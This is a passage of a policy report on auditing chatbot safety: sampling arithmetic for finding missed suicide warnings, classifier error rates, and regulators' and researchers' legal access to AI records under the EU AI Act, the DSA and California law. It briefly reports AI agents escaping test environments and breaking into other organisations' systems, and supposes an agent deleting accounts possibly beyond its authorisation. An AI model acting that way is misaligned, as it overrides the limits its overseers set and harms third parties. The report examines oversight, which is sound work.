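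| Chatterji and colleagues | Logged-in adult ChatGPT users | 1.1 million | 1.9% of messages on relationships and personal reflection |
| Phang and colleagues | ChatGPT voice users, many chosen for heavy use | Over 3 million | A small group accounts for much of the emotional use |
| OpenAI | Weekly ChatGPT users | Not stated | 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent |
| Sharma and colleagues | Claude.ai users in one week | 1.5 million | 0.076% with severe potential to distort reality |
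| Karnam and colleagues | 300 paid donors | 138,000 | Health was the commonest topic, at 10.1% |
| Moore and colleagues | 19 people who reported harm | 4,761 | The chatbot discouraged self-harm in 56.4% of 69 cases |

### How many logs an auditor needs

Suppose that 0.05% of Tern's conversations contain signs of suicidal thinking (OpenAI's figure for messages, applied here to conversations) and that Tern misses them in one in ten of those conversations. The auditor draws *n* conversations at random, looking for something that occurs in each with probability *p*. Each conversation lacks it with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* lack it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the chance of seeing at least one case is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

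For signs of suicidal thinking, *p* is 0.0005. For a missed warning it is a tenth of that, 0.00005.

| Conversations drawn | Expected with signs | Chance of at least one | Expected missed warnings | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 39% | 0.05 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 99% | 0.5 | 39% |
| 100,000 | 50 | Over 99.9% | 5 | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | 500 | Over 99.9% | 50 | Over 99.9% |

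An auditor who read a thousand random logs would probably not see any suicidal users, and would have only a 5% chance of finding the failure the audit was meant to detect. Ten thousand logs could be more misleading. They would contain about five conversations with suicidal users, and if Tern misses one warning in ten, the chance that it handled all five properly is 0.9^5, or 59%. The auditor might well report a perfect record. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one missed warning, the auditor needs roughly 3/*p* conversations, where *p* is the fraction of conversations that contain one. For Tern, that is 60,000 conversations.

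Finding one failure is also much easier than measuring how often failures happen. With a million logs, the auditor could expect about 50 misses among 500 relevant conversations and could estimate the failure rate at between about 7% and 13%. Even a million logs may be too few to compare groups. If 2% of Tern's conversations are in Portuguese, they would contain about ten relevant Portuguese conversations and one expected miss, far too few to tell whether Tern does worse in Portuguese than in English.

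The formula also assumes that conversations are independent of one another, which is optimistic. If a few users account for many of the cases, as in the study of emotional use, 50 misses might come from a handful of people. An auditor can reduce this problem by sampling users first and then taking a few conversations from each.

### False alarms and missed warnings

Nobody can read a million conversations, so the auditor will need a classifier to pick out the likely cases. When checked against human readers, a classifier built by McBain and colleagues caught 87% of the conversations about mental health and wrongly flagged 5% of the others. Two-thirds of the conversations it flagged were about mental health.

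Suicidal thinking is much rarer than mental health as a topic. Suppose a classifier with the same error rates searched a million Tern conversations for it. It would find 435 of the 500 real cases. It would also flag 5% of the other 999,500, or about 50,000 false alarms, so fewer than one flagged conversation in a hundred would be real. At two minutes each, one person working full time would need about 42 weeks to read them all. Cutting the false-positive rate helps enormously:

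| Harmless conversations wrongly flagged | False alarms | Real cases found | Share of flagged conversations that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,975 | 435 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 435 | 30% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 435 | 81% |

The table gives too favourable a picture in one respect, because a stricter classifier usually also finds fewer real cases. OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off and compares it to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

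The same arithmetic applies to the 4.90% of conversations that McBain and colleagues reported as touching on mental health. A classifier that wrongly flags 5% of irrelevant conversations would produce about that figure from a dataset with no relevant ones. Unless their classifier had a lower false-alarm rate across the full dataset than in the 370 conversations used to check it, most of the 4.90% could be false alarms. The published margin of error, 4.84% to 4.95%, covers only sampling error.

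Moore and colleagues set a high cut-off for their classifier to flag a message, which avoided most false alarms. Two human readers confirmed 69 of the 81 messages it had labelled as suicidal, but only 82 of the 133 it had labelled as violent. The readers checked only flagged messages, so the logs contained at least 69 suicidal messages and possibly more.

A safety audit most needs to find the cases that the classifier missed, which is hard to do. In the Tern example, the classifier leaves 65 real cases among about 950,000 conversations it did not flag. An auditor who read a thousand of these conversations at random would have less than a 7% chance of finding even one real case. A better plan is to read more of the conversations that scored just below the cut-off, where the teacher's score of 0.62 would fall, and take a smaller random sample from the rest. The auditor would need the provider's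 scores as well as the text to do this. Karnam and colleagues list the files that ChatGPT users can download, and safety scores are not among them.

### What logs leave out

A chat log usually stops when the user stops typing. If the teacher closed Tern at 02:30 and never came back, the log would not show whether she went to sleep, called a friend or harmed herself. Sharma and colleagues looked for signs that users had acted on distorted beliefs or regretted following Claude's advice. They treat their count as a minimum because users may do either without returning to mention it. Moore and colleagues had no diagnoses or health outcomes for most of their 19 participants.

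Surveys can fill some of this gap. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collected 185 reports of harm, of which 32.4% mentioned earlier mental illness and four described a death by suicide. But reports like these cannot show how common such harm is or whether the chatbot caused it.

An experiment gives better evidence of causes. Phang and colleagues randomly assigned 981 people to different versions of ChatGPT and different daily tasks, and measured their well-being over 28 days. Those who used ChatGPT most ended up lonelier and socialised less. But the researchers had assigned the version and the task, not the amount of use, so loneliness may have led to heavy use. They also thought such an experiment should include only people who had agreed to take part, which rules out testing a riskier chatbot on the public without telling them.

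Donors differ from other users, and each stage of recruitment can make them less typical. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) began with 2,884 experienced online survey workers who used ChatGPT every week. Of these, 767 donated their histories and 425 of the donors supplied usable records for a follow-up, about 15% of the original group. Donors may also choose which conversations to share. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) started with 553 donated transcripts from the companion apps Replika and Character.AI and kept 145 after removing short ones and role-play unconnected with the user's real life. The Replika transcripts had an average length of 564 turns but a median of 30, because a few very long ones raised the average. Since Moore and colleagues kept only logs that showed delusions, their study cannot be used to estimate how many users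 develop them.

Providers hold nearly all the logs, so they decide what to count. The aggregated report for March put Tern's crisis-line rate at 97%, but it counted only the 1,840 conversations that scored above the threshold. Suppose that all of these came from people who needed help, as did another 460 that scored lower and were not shown a crisis line. Tern would then have shown one in about 1,785 of 2,300 cases, or 78%. To guard against this, the auditor needs to choose the sample, or at least see the rule that produced it and the number of conversations it excluded.

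### When the log records actions

Suppose the teacher's school also uses Tern as an agent to manage its computer accounts. The log now contains commands and their results as well as messages. Tern searched for unused accounts, found 40, deleted them and told the school it had finished.

Unlike a chat log, this log records part of the outcome, so the auditor can compare what Tern reported with what it did. But the log alone may not show whether the deletion was a mistake, because that depends on what the school had authorised. The auditor also needs a record of the permissions Tern had at the time.

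An agent's failure rate also depends on whether failures are counted per step or per session. If Tern takes a harmful action once in every 10,000 steps, and a typical session has 500 steps, the chance of at least one harmful action in a session is 1 − 0.9999^500, or about 5%. The provider could describe the same agent as failing in 0.01% of steps or in about 5% of sessions.

An agent's log also raises different privacy problems because it may contain passwords, private code or the records of pupils who have never used Tern. Removing file and account names would protect the pupils but could make it impossible to work out which account Tern deleted. The provider's log covers only Tern's side of the exchange. If it shows a successful deletion but the account still exists, the auditor will need the school's server logs, which the provider does not hold.

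## What can regulators and legally required auditors already see?

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to order AI providers to hand over documents about their models and to open the models to inspection. A law passed in California will require large chatbot companies to show their child-safety files to an outside auditor. Neither the EU law nor the California law makes clear whether the regulator or the auditor may read users' conversations.

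### The documents EU law requires

The EU's AI Act has rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies can build into their products. The model behind Tern would be one. Extra rules apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, whose failures could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

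WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's bulletin, summarises the duties. Those in Article 53 apply to general-purpose models in general, with some exemptions for open-source ones, and those in Article 55 only to models with systemic risk. Together they should produce these documents:

| Document | Article | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation of the model | 53 | The Commission's AI Office and national authorities, on request |
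| Guide to the model's abilities and limits | 53 | Companies that build on the model |
| Copyright policy | 53 | Nobody automatically |
| Summary of the training data | 53 | The public |
| Records of evaluations, including deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave | 55 | The AI Office, on request |
| Assessment of systemic risks, and the measures against them | 55 | The AI Office, on request |
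| Reports of serious incidents | 55 | The AI Office, without undue delay |

Annex XI to the Act lists what the technical documentation must contain. For any general-purpose model, the provider must give the release date, architecture, number of parameters and acceptable-use rules. It must also describe where the training data came from and how it selected and filtered that data, report the computing power and energy used in training, and explain its main design choices and what the model is meant to optimise for. For a model with systemic risk, the provider must add its evaluation methods and results, any adaptations of the model (including fine-tuning) and, where relevant, how the software components fit together.

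This documentation would have covered more of the GPT-4o sycophancy case than companies usually publish. A provider that starts rewarding thumbs-up ratings has changed what its model optimises for, and Article 53 requires it to keep the documentation up to date. But Annex XI requires only descriptions. The Commission would have to separately request the weight on each reward signal, the date of each training run, the name of the manager who approved it, and anything like Tern's 0.80 threshold or the earlier versions of its system prompt.

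It could not yet hold GPT-4o's provider to these duties in any case. GPT-4o came out in 2024, and providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### Requests for information

*Article 91*, as the European Commission publishes it, lets the Commission request all of these documents, "or any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether the provider is complying with the Act. The additional information is more useful for an audit because it can include records that no rule required the provider to write, such as the log of a fine-tuning run or staff emails about a fall in a safety score. A request cannot recover deleted records, so if Tern's provider overwrote its February system prompt in March, the Commission could not obtain it in June.

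The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for what they send. The maximum fine under the rules for general-purpose models is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

According to WSGR Data Advisor, the AI Office has described informal "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as its preferred first tool and expects them to continue now that it has formal powers. These talks are quicker than a legal request and probably friendlier. But the provider chooses what to share, and outsiders can't tell whether it shared its fine-tuning records or only a slide presentation.

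### Inspecting the model

*Article 92*, also on the European Commission's site, lets the AI Office go beyond requesting documents and evaluate a model, after consulting a board of member states' representatives. The AI Office may do this to check compliance, but only if the information it obtained under Article 91 was insufficient. It may also do so to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. In that case it does not have to request documents first.

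The Act mentions access through an API and to source code, and leaves the details to later rules. The Commission adopted these rules in July 2026 as *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026), which defines access broadly. Access may extend to the model's weights, its source code and the computers that host it. Evaluators may inspect and change the system's state while they interact with the model, and may receive every level of access that the provider's own employees have. These forms of access are not an exhaustive list. The provider must also remove technical constraints that would materially impede the evaluation, such as a query cap that makes a large test impossible.

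The Commission does not always get all of this. Each decision must specify the access required, which must suit the purpose of the evaluation. This is sensible because Goyal and colleagues found that the access auditors need depends on the question they are trying to answer.

The regulation also lets the Commission require a provider to switch off any logging that could track the Commission's own access, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Suppose an evaluator sends Tern 500 messages from a person in distress. If the provider could watch them arrive, it could adjust the filter overnight and present a better chatbot the next day. The precaution is reasonable, but it leaves the provider with no record of its own with which to dispute a result. The Commission will need very good notes of what its evaluators typed, because it must give a provider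 at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings before imposing a fine.

### Who may do the inspecting

The Commission may appoint outside experts to run an evaluation. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list, by public procurement or directly from the scientific panel. To judge their independence, it must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, whether it has appointed them before, and whether they have had a contract with any provider in at least the previous 12 months.

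That last item could be awkward because most of today's outside evaluators learned their trade under contracts with the providers. Those who know the systems best may also have the most ties to explain. Under the regulation, the Commission weighs such contracts, but they do not automatically disqualify an evaluator. A strict ban would leave very few candidates. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, says that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models.

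Experts must keep business secrets confidential and maintain proper security throughout their appointment. The Commission can dismiss an expert who fails to do so, and the provider may object to an expert in writing, with reasons. The provider's secrets therefore go only to a small group with a legal duty of confidence.

The Commission has few people to use these powers. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A team of 36 can read a lot of documentation, but it could not evaluate a dozen providers' models in depth at once, especially as the models change every few months.

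### What the Commission has asked for so far

The Commission used Article 91 within a month. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), drawing on a report by the news site Euractiv, describes two sets of requests. The set sent to more than 30 companies concerned copyright, including the public summaries of training data. Only a smaller group of leading developers, which the Commission did not name, received questions about security and safety.

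Those questions covered how the provider protects the model from theft, what access it gives outside evaluators, what it does with their recommendations, and how it monitors use of the model after release. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests left out some developers because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

By October the Commission had turned to particular incidents. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cites a Euronews report, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), that both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents. The Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. If the report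 is right, this is a small but useful test of the difference between voluntary and compulsory disclosure, because the regulator, companies and events were the same in both cases.

The Commission may not be satisfied with OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies yet. On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quoted a Commission spokesperson who said it was still assessing them. Stanciuc also describes a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission can demand records before then, because the July regulation lets it use its powers to request information and evaluate models before it opens the proceedings that can lead to a fine.

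Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents, because it exempts research and the agents escaped during tests. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Soares (2026) quotes the legal scholar Gianmarco Gori, who describes the Act as "product legislation" built around the moment a product reaches the market. The Commission told Soares that a provider's duties on systemic risk last from the start of a model's main training run until the model is retired. If Gori's doubts prevail, a provider could refuse to hand over records about a model it had not released, even if that model had broken into another company. The Commission's reading fits the purpose of the rules better, but no court has ruled on it.

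Soares also reports that OpenAI failed to file an incident report that the Act required. In May 2026 its models had got out of a test and interacted with RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages. The AI Office had to learn about the incident in some other way, even though an incident report is the one safety document it should receive without asking.

### Could the Commission read chat logs?

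None of the documents on the EU's list is a chat log. An incident report comes closest, since it might quote the conversation that led to the harm. The "additional information" in Article 91 could include conversations, because the wording does not exclude them, but only if they are necessary to assess compliance with the Act.

If the Commission asked for 100,000 random Tern conversations to find out how often the chatbot misses signs of suicidal thinking, it would have to name a duty that the conversations would test. If Tern's model has systemic risk, the obvious choice is the duty to assess and reduce that risk. The provider could reply that the Act is meant to address dangers such as help with weapons or loss of control over a model, and that the crisis line is part of the Tern app, not the underlying model. The Commission could answer that the Act's definition of systemic risk includes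 serious effects on public health, and that an app with hundreds of millions of users can have such effects.

The Commission's case would be strongest if the provider had itself relied on real conversations. If Tern's risk assessment cited the 97% crisis-line rate, the Commission would need some of the underlying conversations to check it. EU data protection law would still give the Commission reason to request only the smallest sample that would answer the question, and probably a pseudonymised one.

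The argument from Article 92 is weaker, because the July regulation covers access to the model, and a stored conversation is not part of a model. The regulation allows access at every level an employee has, and some of a provider's employees can presumably open flagged conversations, so a regulator could argue that it should be able to open them too. But a provider that refused access would have a good chance of winning.

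The requests so far haven't tested any of this. A provider could answer the August questions about monitoring for misuse by describing its classifiers. The requests about escaped agents may come closer to interaction logs, since the obvious evidence of what an agent did is its command log. Those logs come from the companies' own tests, so they should contain few user secrets, but they may contain data from the organisations the agents broke into.

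ChatGPT's new status under the Digital Services Act gives the Commission and vetted researchers a separate route to data, under that law's Article 40.

### California's child safety audits

SB 1119, which became law on 10 September 2026, will require companies that offer companion chatbots to children in California to hire outside auditors to check their compliance. From July 2027 these companies must assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed version of a chatbot, and must have a written protocol for responding to signs of suicide or self-harm. The first audit is due by 1 January 2029, or before launch for chatbots released later, with further audits every two years. A major change that increases the risk to children also requires an audit before its release.

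Under section 21814 of the final text, which CalMatters publishes, the auditor gets access to "all documentation reasonably necessary" for the audit. The operator has to keep this documentation for as long as it offers the chatbot, plus five years. For Tern, the documentation would surely include the risk assessment, the test results and the crisis protocol. The auditor should also get the guardrail specification, because it puts the protocol into practice. Access to fine-tuning records is less certain, because an operator that builds its chatbot on another company's model may not have them.

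The law doesn't define "documentation", so it is unclear whether the term covers chat logs. An operator could argue that it means policies, assessments and test reports, not a child's conversations. An auditor could reply that the audit report has to describe whether the operator "established and adhered to" its policies, which an auditor can't determine from the policies alone.

The law, however, defines the audit as an assessment of "internal controls, processes, and systems", and an operator will say an auditor can examine those without reading any chats. The law's privacy rules do not necessarily prevent an auditor from seeing chats, because they let an operator share a child's personal information where necessary to comply with state law.

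To protect trade secrets, security, privacy or public safety, the operator may also require the auditor to work on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and the copying, keeping or removal of material. An auditor can easily read a crisis protocol under those conditions, but would struggle to check 60,000 conversations for missed warnings unless the operator also allowed the auditor to run a classifier on its computers.

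The state's Attorney General, who can sue operators that break the law, sees much less than the auditor:

- Within 30 business days of receiving the audit report, the operator sends the Attorney General a summary. An officer of the company attests that it is accurate, but not under penalty of perjury.
- The Attorney General may obtain the report itself only "for cause", a term the law leaves undefined.
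- The operator may then make reasonable redactions to protect trade secrets and individual privacy, as long as it gives notice and a reason.
- The report stays confidential, although the Attorney General may use it to enforce the law. The public gets a high-level summary on the operator's website.

The summary is the weak point because an Attorney General needs cause to request the full report, and that cause is most likely to come from the summary, which the company wrote about itself. An earlier draft required the auditor to send the full report directly to the Attorney General.

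Operators with less than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year are exempt from audits until 2032. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) cites an estimate of more than 100 companion chatbot apps in active use worldwide, and few of their makers are likely to earn that much. The exemption spares small companies a heavy cost, but their chatbots can be just as dangerous to the children who use them.

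### Which version of section 21814 applies

The legislature passed a short and a long version of section 21814. The short version applies if AB 1405 has become law and takes effect on or before 1 January 2027. Otherwise, the long version applies.

CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) records that the bill became law on 9 September. Under California's constitution, an ordinary statute takes effect on the first 1 January that falls at least 90 days after its enactment. The 90 days end on 8 December, so AB 1405 should take effect on 1 January 2027, just in time. Most of its duties begin only in 2029, but a statute can be in effect before its duties start, so the short version should apply.

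The official summary of SB 1119 still describes a lead auditor who certifies the results under penalty of perjury, but that requirement and the detailed rules on the auditor's independence appear only in the long version of the bill. AB 1405 is meant to supply the independence rules instead. It creates a public register of AI auditors and, from 1 January 2029, bars unregistered auditors from auditing compliance with state law. Registered auditors may not audit their own work or look for a job with the client during the audit, and they must sign a statement that they followed the act's rules. An earlier draft would also have barred them from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit.

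Existing chatbots need their first audit by 1 January 2029, the same day auditor registration becomes compulsory. An operator that commissions its audit in 2028 could therefore use an unregistered auditor, who would have to meet SB 1119's definition of "independent" but not AB 1405's detailed rules.

AB 1405 also requires a registered auditor's report to describe any material gaps in the evidence, systems or access available for the audit, which is one of the most useful provisions in either law. If Tern's provider refused to show any conversations, the report should disclose the refusal. AB 1405 also requires auditors to keep the documents that support their results for at least 10 years, while SB 1119 lets operators restrict what auditors copy or keep. Neither act explains which rule takes precedence.

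### The conversations an operator must keep

Under section 21812.5 of SB 1119, from July 2027 an operator must preserve chats with children if the chats indicate serious self-harm or a risk of it. It must keep them for at least three years in a form that it can export. The duty begins when the operator has notified a parent of a credible and imminent threat, or when it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot.

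Both situations depend on what the operator noticed. If a child wrote the teacher's message, "Honestly, everyone would manage fine without me", and Tern's classifier scored it 0.62, the operator would not detect a threat, notify anyone or have to keep the chat. Even when an operator does detect a threat, the law lets it connect the child directly to a crisis line instead of telling a parent, and doing so does not trigger the duty to keep the chat.

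One draft that lawmakers considered would have had children's conversations deleted within 48 hours by default, destroying most of the evidence. A later draft would have made operators keep every conversation with a child for as long as they offered the chatbot, plus 10 years, which would have created an enormous archive of children's private thoughts. Keeping selected chats for three years is a reasonable compromise on privacy, but it works much better for investigating a known tragedy than for discovering how often a safeguard fails.

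The section does not give auditors or the Attorney General a right to read the preserved chats. Parents can still request their child's data under California's privacy law, and a court could order an operator to produce the chats in a lawsuit.

### The clause that would have helped researchers

Early drafts of SB 1119 also covered researchers' access to audit information. The March 2026 draft allowed the Attorney General to share audit reports with "qualified researchers". By 28 April, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee, the bill required the Attorney General to set up a process for giving these researchers anonymised, aggregated audit data for academic study. A later draft included this process and also allowed specific information from a report to be disclosed to a researcher under a confidentiality agreement.

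The last amendments struck out all of it. In the final text, the section that had contained the process only requires the Attorney General to set up a way for consumers to complain. The term "qualified researcher" no longer appears in the law.

Business groups had objected from the start. In *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and four other associations, they argued that the Attorney General should not share audit reports with anyone outside government. They wrote that sharing sensitive business information with academics and advocacy organisations would create serious risks for companies and could lead to conflicts of interest, without making anyone more accountable. They also said that there were too few qualified auditors, no clear standards to audit against, and little evidence that outside audits improve safety. They added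 that companies had spent millions of dollars on audits under the EU's Digital Services Act.

The objection to sharing full reports is somewhat convincing, since a report might describe a safeguard's weak points. It is much less convincing against sharing anonymised, aggregated data. The best argument against sharing that data, which the letter did not make, is that most operators are exempt until 2032, so the data might cover so few companies that a reader could work out which one had performed badly. Lawmakers could have addressed this by delaying publication or combining several years of data. The letter's signatories asked for the deletion, but the drafts do not show whether the letter caused it.

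Researchers lost the chance to compare audit findings across companies and will have to rely on the summaries that operators post about themselves. No draft offered researchers access to chat logs.

### Other American rules

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. The FTC used its power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It asked how the companies test for harm to children before and after release, how they process what users type, and how they use or share personal information from conversations. A company can answer such questions without handing over the conversations.

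California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to the largest developers. According to CalMatters' page on AB 1405, they must write, follow and publish a framework explaining their approach to safety. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, generally within 15 days, and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They may redact what they publish but must keep the unredacted version for five years. The law is aimed at disasters that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so a chatbot's response to one suicidal user is outside its main focus.

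New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Neither state's law gives outside auditors a right to inspect records. California's SB 813, signed on the same day as AB 1405, sets rules for organisations that verify compliance with state law, according to CIO Dive.

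The nearest thing to a national audit requirement is a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. Under it, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported on 3 December in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may be in place before anyone has settled what they should check the companies against. The Accord gives the auditors no legal right to any record, and what they see will depend on their contracts.

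The table shows who may see each kind of record. "Unsettled" means the wording could support access, but nobody has yet established that it does.

| Law and viewer | Model documentation | Fine-tuning records | Guardrail specification | Chat logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 91: European Commission | Yes | Yes, if necessary to assess compliance | Yes, if necessary to assess compliance | Unsettled |
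| AI Act, Article 92: Commission and its experts | Mainly through Article 91; access here is to the model, its code and its hosting | Unsettled | Partly, through access to the system | Unsettled, on weaker grounds |
| SB 1119: auditor | Yes, if reasonably necessary | Unsettled | Probably | Unsettled |
| SB 1119: Attorney General | Audit summary; redacted report for cause | Only what the report contains | Only what the report contains | No right under the audit rules |
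| FTC orders of 2025: FTC | Answers about testing and monitoring | Not a stated subject | Answers about how chatbots process messages | Answers about how companies use them |
| SB 53: California authorities and the public | Published frameworks and reports; risk summaries for the state | No | No | No |
| RAISE Act: New York authorities and the public | Published frameworks; incident reports for the state | No | No | No |
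| White House Accord: outside auditors | Depends on contract | Depends on contract | Depends on contract | Depends on contract |

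## What can independent researchers demand by law?

Outside researchers' strongest legal claim on a provider's records comes from Article 40 of the EU's 2022 Digital Services Act (DSA), which lets vetted researchers obtain data that a company has never published. So far, Article 40 has produced much more paperwork than data. It will apply to ChatGPT from January 2027, but it is unclear whether it covers all of ChatGPT's conversations. Outside researchers cannot apply to examine a model under Article 92 of the AI Act, and California's legislators removed the clause that would have given them audit data.

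### Who can apply

Article 40 covers only services that the European Commission has designated as "very large", meaning they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Suppose Tern is one of them, and a team at a university in Lisbon wants to know whether it misses more signs of suicidal thinking in Portuguese than in English. *Article 40 DSA*, a guide from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, lists seven conditions for becoming a vetted researcher.

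| Condition | What the Lisbon team might offer |
|---|---|
| Affiliation to a research organisation | Employment contracts with the university |
| Independence from commercial interests | A signed declaration that covers this project |
| Disclosure of funding | Who is paying, how much and for how long |
| Ability to keep the data secure and confidential | A security plan and an assessment of the risks to users' privacy |
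| Data and time frame necessary and proportionate | Reasons for needing individual messages, and only from certain months |
| Research on systemic risks in the EU, or on measures against them | An explanation of how missed warnings endanger users |
| Free publication of the results | A written commitment |

The DSA's long list of systemic risks includes threats to public health, to minors and to people's physical and mental well-being, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025). The Lisbon project fits the list easily, but a study of whether Tern writes good poetry would not.

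The team would not have to be in Lisbon or anywhere else in the EU. Seiling, Iglesias Keller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* that the law requires the research to be about risks in the EU but does not limit where the researchers live. Charities can also qualify if they do scientific research in the public interest, but a freelance journalist who is not affiliated with a qualifying organisation cannot.

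### From application to data

The team applies through an online portal, either to the Digital Services Coordinator in its own country (the national authority for the DSA) or to the coordinator in the country where the provider has its EU base. The coordinator in the provider's country decides in both cases. For most of the largest services, that is Coimisiún na Meán in Dublin, which will also handle applications about ChatGPT because OpenAI's European company is Irish.

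The detailed procedure is in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), known as the delegated act, which took effect in October 2025:

1. The coordinator has 80 working days to decide, and can take longer if it gives reasons.
2. If it approves the application, it sends the provider a "reasoned request". This is a formal demand that sets out the data, the way the team will get access to it, and the dates when access starts and ends.
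3. The provider has 15 days to ask for changes under Article 40(5) of the DSA.
4. If the provider disagrees with the coordinator's decision on those changes, it has five working days to propose mediation. The two sides then have 20 working days to agree on a mediator and begin, and the mediation can last up to 40 working days.

If every stage took the maximum time, the team would wait more than seven months, not counting the coordinator's time considering the changes. The mediation rules favour the coordinator, which can refuse to take part and whose decision stands if the two sides fail to agree. The provider also pays all the costs. But either side can go to court at any point. *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a note by the law firm Matheson, advises that a provider may have to use Irish appeal routes as soon as the request arrives if it believes the researchers are not entitled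 to any data.

Article 40(5) allows a provider to ask for changes to a data request on only two grounds. One is that it does not have access to the data, which Tern's provider could argue if it had already deleted the chats. The other is that giving access would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. The provider might use this ground if the team asked for the exact score at which Tern's crisis line appears. Under the delegated act, commercial considerations are a reason to change how researchers get the data, but they do not automatically justify refusing it.

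Users' privacy is not a separate ground. Before sending the request, the coordinator is supposed to check that the team has a legal basis for handling personal data, and can consult the data protection authority. Under the delegated act, a reasoned request also imposes a legal obligation on the provider for the purposes of EU data protection law, so Tern's provider could not simply reply that the law forbids it to share personal data.

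### Knowing what to ask for

Researchers have to describe the data they want without having seen it. Seiling and colleagues quote an earlier paper that calls this a "standoff", because companies expect precise requests for records whose existence they have not disclosed. The Lisbon team might not know that Tern stores a self-harm score with every message, so it might never ask for the scores.

The delegated act requires each designated provider to publish a catalogue of the data that researchers may request, with the data's structure and a suggested way of providing access. The catalogue should cover the data behind the provider's own risk assessments, but it does not have to be complete, and researchers may request data it leaves out. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports a September talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute,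 who found the catalogues underdeveloped and highly superficial.

The coordinator also decides how the team will access the data. The provider might send it to the university, or the team might have to work in a secure processing environment, a computer system from which they cannot copy the data. Chat logs would almost certainly require the secure environment. Its operator must supply enough computing power for the project, and the provider may not forbid standard analysis tools unless the reasoned request says so. These rules are much better for research than California's audit law, which lets a company restrict even note-taking. The provider must also supply any codebooks and change logs the team needs to understand the data.

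But the rules make it hard for anyone else to check the results. According to Coimisiún na Meán's guide, vetted researchers may not share the data with peer reviewers or reuse it for another project. A second team that doubted the Lisbon findings would have to apply for access itself.

### The route to public data

Article 40(12) gives researchers a separate right to publicly accessible data on a very large service, in real time where technically possible. They apply directly to the provider and don't need a university post, but they must still be free of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and study systemic risks in the EU.

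This right is valuable for studying social networks, where millions of posts are public, but much less useful for studying chatbots, because most conversations with them are private. It might cover chats that users publish through a shared link, but people are unlikely to publish the conversations that matter most to a study of suicidal intent.

### Does ChatGPT's designation cover ordinary chats?

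On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, joining Google Search and Bing. According to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*, it is the first generative AI service in the DSA's strictest tier, so researchers have no right under Article 40 to the records of stand-alone companion apps such as Replika. OpenAI's new duties apply from January 2027.

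The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results "in any format". In February 2026, Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* argued that the definition should include a chatbot that writes an answer instead of listing links. The Commission agreed, calling ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine.

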